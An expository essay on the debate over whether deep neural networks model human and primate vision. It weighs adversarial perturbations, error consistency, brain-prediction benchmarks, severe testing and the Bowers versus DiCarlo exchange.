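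A fairer premise is that a good model disagrees with a person no more than another person does. Nobody can test this with an adversarial search, because the search would need a brain's gradient. But we can use error consistency to make the same comparison on pictures that haven't been optimised, and the networks of 2021 clearly failed that test. Later work found that blurring the test pictures makes some models' errors much more like people's, so part of the gap may come from fine detail. The argument's conclusion is still right about judgements, but ordinary mistakes support it at least as well as adversarial ones.

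Wichmann and Geirhos imagine two sets of pictures. The first contains adversarial images and unusual viewpoints, on which people do well and networks could score 0%. The second contains distorted pictures on which networks do well and people consistently fail. They argue that this split would be impossible if people and networks recognised images in similar ways. The second set is weaker evidence, because selecting pictures by who got them right would also produce some split between two people. The adversarial images are stronger evidence because they can be made from nearly any photograph.

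This evidence does not refute the weakest claim, that artificial networks can predict responses to ordinary photographs very well. A network can do this and still fail on images found by searching for ones that fool it.

### Good predictions from the wrong features

Bowers and colleagues mainly object to the inference that networks resemble brains because they predict human vision well. Researchers often call networks the best models of human vision because they predict people's errors and neurons' responses better than other models do. Bowers and colleagues borrow an example from other researchers, in which a digital clock predicts the time on a mechanical clock perfectly although the two work quite differently. An intervention, such as taking out the battery, would reveal the difference. Adversarial pictures are a similar kind of intervention because they separate patterns that normally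 occur together.

One experiment shows that a good match can be misleading. Researchers added a small patch of pixels to each photograph in a set, placed so that its position revealed the photograph's category, and trained a network on them. They then compared the network with recordings from macaque inferior temporal (IT) cortex by checking whether pairs of pictures that produced very different responses in one also did so in the other. When categories with similar IT responses had patches close together, the network matched IT about as well as networks trained on natural photographs did. It did so by using the position of the patch, which has nothing to do with how monkeys recognise objects.

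The researchers had arranged the patches to produce this result, so it shows that this can happen but not how often it does with natural photographs. But a similar gap appeared without being arranged in the experiments on controlling IT neurons. Models that predicted the neurons' responses about equally well were tested on the harder task of changing those responses, and some did much better than others. Bowers and colleagues are therefore right that a high score on ordinary photographs isn't enough to establish shared representations.

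Predicting brain data well also does little to show which network design is right. *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict* (2021) reports that trained networks account for 57% more of the explainable variance in human IT than untrained ones, and that fitting the networks' features to the brain data improves the match by a further 124%. Much of the agreement therefore comes from the fitting. Network rankings can also change with the data. Bowers and colleagues found that scores on two tests of primary visual cortex correlated at only 0.42 on Brain-Score, a public set of benchmarks that compares networks with brains and behaviour. One network scored 0.783 on one test and 0.245 on the other.

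They recommend what the philosopher Deborah Mayo calls severe tests, which are very likely to refute a model if, and only if, it is wrong in a relevant way. An adversarial search doesn't meet this definition because it can also defeat a model that is wrong only in trivial ways. Controlled experiments that change one feature at a time come closer. Error Statistics' *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)* (2026) gives the example of a figure whose parts are rearranged but otherwise unchanged, so that what was above is now below. People then classify the figure differently, but the network doesn't. This is the opposite of an adversarial failure, since the network is insensitive to a change that matters to people.

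### Faults to repair, or a reason to look elsewhere

In 2023 *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published the article by Bowers and colleagues with replies from other researchers. In one reply, *Let's move forward*, DiCarlo, Yamins and colleagues (2023) accept that no current network is a perfect model, but argue that networks are the leading models because critics offer nothing better. They propose turning each reported failure into a benchmark. This continues a programme set out by Schrimpf and colleagues (2020), in which researchers build models, test them against all the available data, discard the less accurate ones and improve the rest.

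DiCarlo and colleagues had already added a benchmark based on one experiment from the critics' list, which tests whether recognition depends on how the parts of an object fit together. They report that some networks match people about as well as the noise in the human data allows. In the original experiment, all four networks tested had failed. Bowers and colleagues welcome the new benchmark but want it to score how well a network reproduces the effect of each manipulation, not just its overall accuracy.

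Golan, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *Deep neural networks are not a single hypothesis*, defend networks differently. In principle a network can implement any computation, so they regard networks as a language for stating hypotheses, and failures such as adversarial sensitivity as "bugs" of particular models. Op de Beeck and Bracci (2023) likewise see networks as a general framework for psychology. This defense supports using networks as a method but gives up the general claim that they mimic brains, which cannot be tested until someone specifies a network. Even if a suitable network exists, training may not find it.

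In their reply, *Clarifying status of DNNs as models of human vision*, Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) say that they never proposed abandoning networks. They object to relying on uncontrolled predictions and playing down failures, and point out that the problem of adversarial images was still unsolved. It remains unsolved in 2026, although the best robust networks have made it much smaller.

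A good test of DiCarlo's approach is whether repairing one fault makes a network more like a brain in ways the repair didn't target. Adversarial training partly passes this test. Engineers developed it to resist attacks, not to model vision, yet networks trained this way correctly predicted perturbations that make people name a different animal and others that override an IT site's preferences. Bowers and colleagues write that networks rarely make counter-intuitive predictions that controlled experiments later confirm, and these are two strong exceptions. But the repair doesn't make networks human-like in general. Wichmann and Geirhos report that adversarially trained networks do particularly badly on rotated and low-contrast pictures, and those tested so far don't share people's category boundaries.

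Bowers and colleagues also object that people don't need adversarial training. This is a good reason to reject adversarial training as a model of how people learn to see, but a weaker reason to reject a robust network as a model of adult vision, because two systems can reach the same result by learning in different ways.

The alternatives that Bowers and colleagues favour also have a limitation. One of them, JIM, recognises objects in simple line drawings by their parts and the relations between them, and it explains some experimental results better than current networks do. But it can't process photographs, so researchers can't use it to predict which faint change to a photograph would mislead a person. Networks look worse partly because they give a definite answer for every picture, which makes their errors easy to find. Bowers and colleagues consider the ability to process photographs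 optional. That is reasonable for a theory of how people use shape, but explaining sensitivity to small perturbations requires a model that can process photographs.

Wichmann, Kornblith and Geirhos (2023), in *Neither hype nor gloom do DNNs justice*, take a middle position. They want models that both predict and explain, and expect many of today's failures to be temporary. Progress on robust networks partly supports their optimism, but resisting attacks has turned out to be a separate achievement from seeing as people do.

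### What a system can do and what a test reveals

People and networks may differ less in what they can detect than in how they perform in a given experiment. Veerabadran and colleagues credit this point to Chaz Firestone, who distinguishes a system's competence, meaning its underlying knowledge and capacities, from its performance in a particular test. For example, people show no sign of being affected by a faint perturbation when they name a single photograph, but they show a slight sensitivity to it when they choose between two versions.

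The test can also make a network look worse than it is, because a classifier has to pick a label and can't output "a panda with a faint pattern on it". Veerabadran and colleagues avoided this problem by asking people and a network the same question about pairs of perturbed pictures, without requiring either to name the object. The network still made the predicted choice far more often than people did, so the answer format can't explain this gap.

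Limits of eyesight might explain some of the difference between people and networks. If a pattern is too fine for the eye, people's failure to respond to it doesn't show how their visual cortex would process it. A network could then be a good model of the cortex but not of vision as a whole, which includes the eye. However, blurring the attacked networks' input to imitate the eye didn't reliably make the perturbations work better on people.

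Veerabadran and colleagues suspect that the larger causes are what networks learn and how they are built. Networks learn from less varied data than people do, usually only to classify. They represent three-dimensional scenes implicitly at best, and most lack feedback connections. The researchers cite work in which reducing each of these differences made networks more robust. If they are right, the gap is mainly one of competence, and better tests alone won't close it.

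### Whether the fragile patterns are errors

The argument against mimicry is based on the assumption that a network is making a mistake when it responds to a perturbation. Ilyas and colleagues complicated that assumption by showing that some perturbations contain patterns that help classify new photographs. Buckner asks whether such patterns are real properties of objects that people happen not to notice.

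Buckner connects the question to a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Something is "grue" if it is green before a certain date or blue after it. Every green emerald found before that date is also grue, so the observations fit "emeralds are green" and "emeralds are grue" equally well. The philosopher W. V. Quine argued that people expect emeralds to stay green because evolution shaped their sense of similarity around properties that were useful to their ancestors. Buckner suggests that networks, which have a different history, may pick out other properties that are just as useful for prediction.

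Such a property could be real. Some animals have an extra type of colour-detecting cell and can see contrasts in a bird's feathers that most people can't. But a pattern can also be predictive without belonging to the object. A lens flare in a photograph helps locate the light source, even though the camera's lens produces it. Buckner calls such a pattern an artefact, and thinks some of the networks' fragile patterns may be artefacts of deep learning.

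A network that labels a slightly altered photograph of a panda "gibbon" is wrong whether or not the pattern it detected is real, because the camera photographed a panda. Buckner notes that artificially made images often have no correct answer, but this applies better to abstract fooling images than to slightly altered photographs. Whether the pattern is real does affect the explanation of the mistake. If it is real, the network relied on a normally reliable sign that someone had added to the image.

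Whether the patterns are real matters less for mimicry than for engineering. A model of human vision shouldn't use patterns that people can't, even if they are real, just as an accurate model of a bird's colour vision would be a poor model of a person's. A classifier that only has to be accurate on natural photographs may benefit from using them.

One way Buckner proposes to identify artefacts is to check whether very different methods find the same pattern. Comparing different networks is a weak check, because they usually learn from similar photographs in similar ways. Human vision is a more independent method, so the small bias in people's choices is some evidence that these perturbations contain more than artefacts. That evidence does not apply to the many patterns that affect only networks.

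### From shared sensitivity to shared mechanism

Perturbations computed on a network also sway people slightly in the same direction. The results of Veerabadran and colleagues count against a shared mechanism as the explanation, although they wrote that a shared sensitivity would be compelling evidence for networks as models of human perception.

Perturbations made with either convolutional or self-attention networks biased people in the predicted direction. Convolutional networks borrow features from the visual cortex, but researchers first developed self-attention for language, so the bias can't depend mainly on a brain-like layout. Veerabadran and colleagues attribute it to higher-order statistics of natural images, such as the way short edges line up into long contours. These are regularities that involve more than the brightness of single points or the correlation between pairs of points.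 A brain and a network that both learn from natural scenes could become sensitive to the same regularities by different means.

In terms of probability, evidence E changes the odds between two explanations by the factor

P(E | shared mechanism) / P(E | shared image statistics only)

If both explanations predict the bias about equally well, this factor is close to 1, and the bias hardly favours one over the other. But it is evidence for both against the view that networks respond only to patterns that have no effect on people.

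But image statistics can't be the whole explanation. The standard and robust networks of Gaziv and colleagues had the same design and learned from the same photographs, yet perturbations from the best robust network affected people far more. Training determines which of the patterns available in natural images a network relies on. Noise in the eyes and neurons may similarly affect which patterns people rely on.

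The two types of network that Veerabadran and colleagues compared were both deep networks that had learned to classify the same photographs. The results therefore rule out one shared design as the main cause, but not a shared way of learning or a shared goal.

Shared errors are better evidence of mechanism when rival mechanisms predict different errors and when experimenters can interfere with the cells involved. Research on the reverse-phi illusion in flies meets both conditions. Tests with broad, fast-moving stripes distinguished between two models of the motion detector, and silencing the T4 and T5 cells abolished the flies' turning response. The experiments with perturbed photographs in people and monkeys changed only the pictures, so they can show which patterns affect a visual system but not which circuits are responsible.
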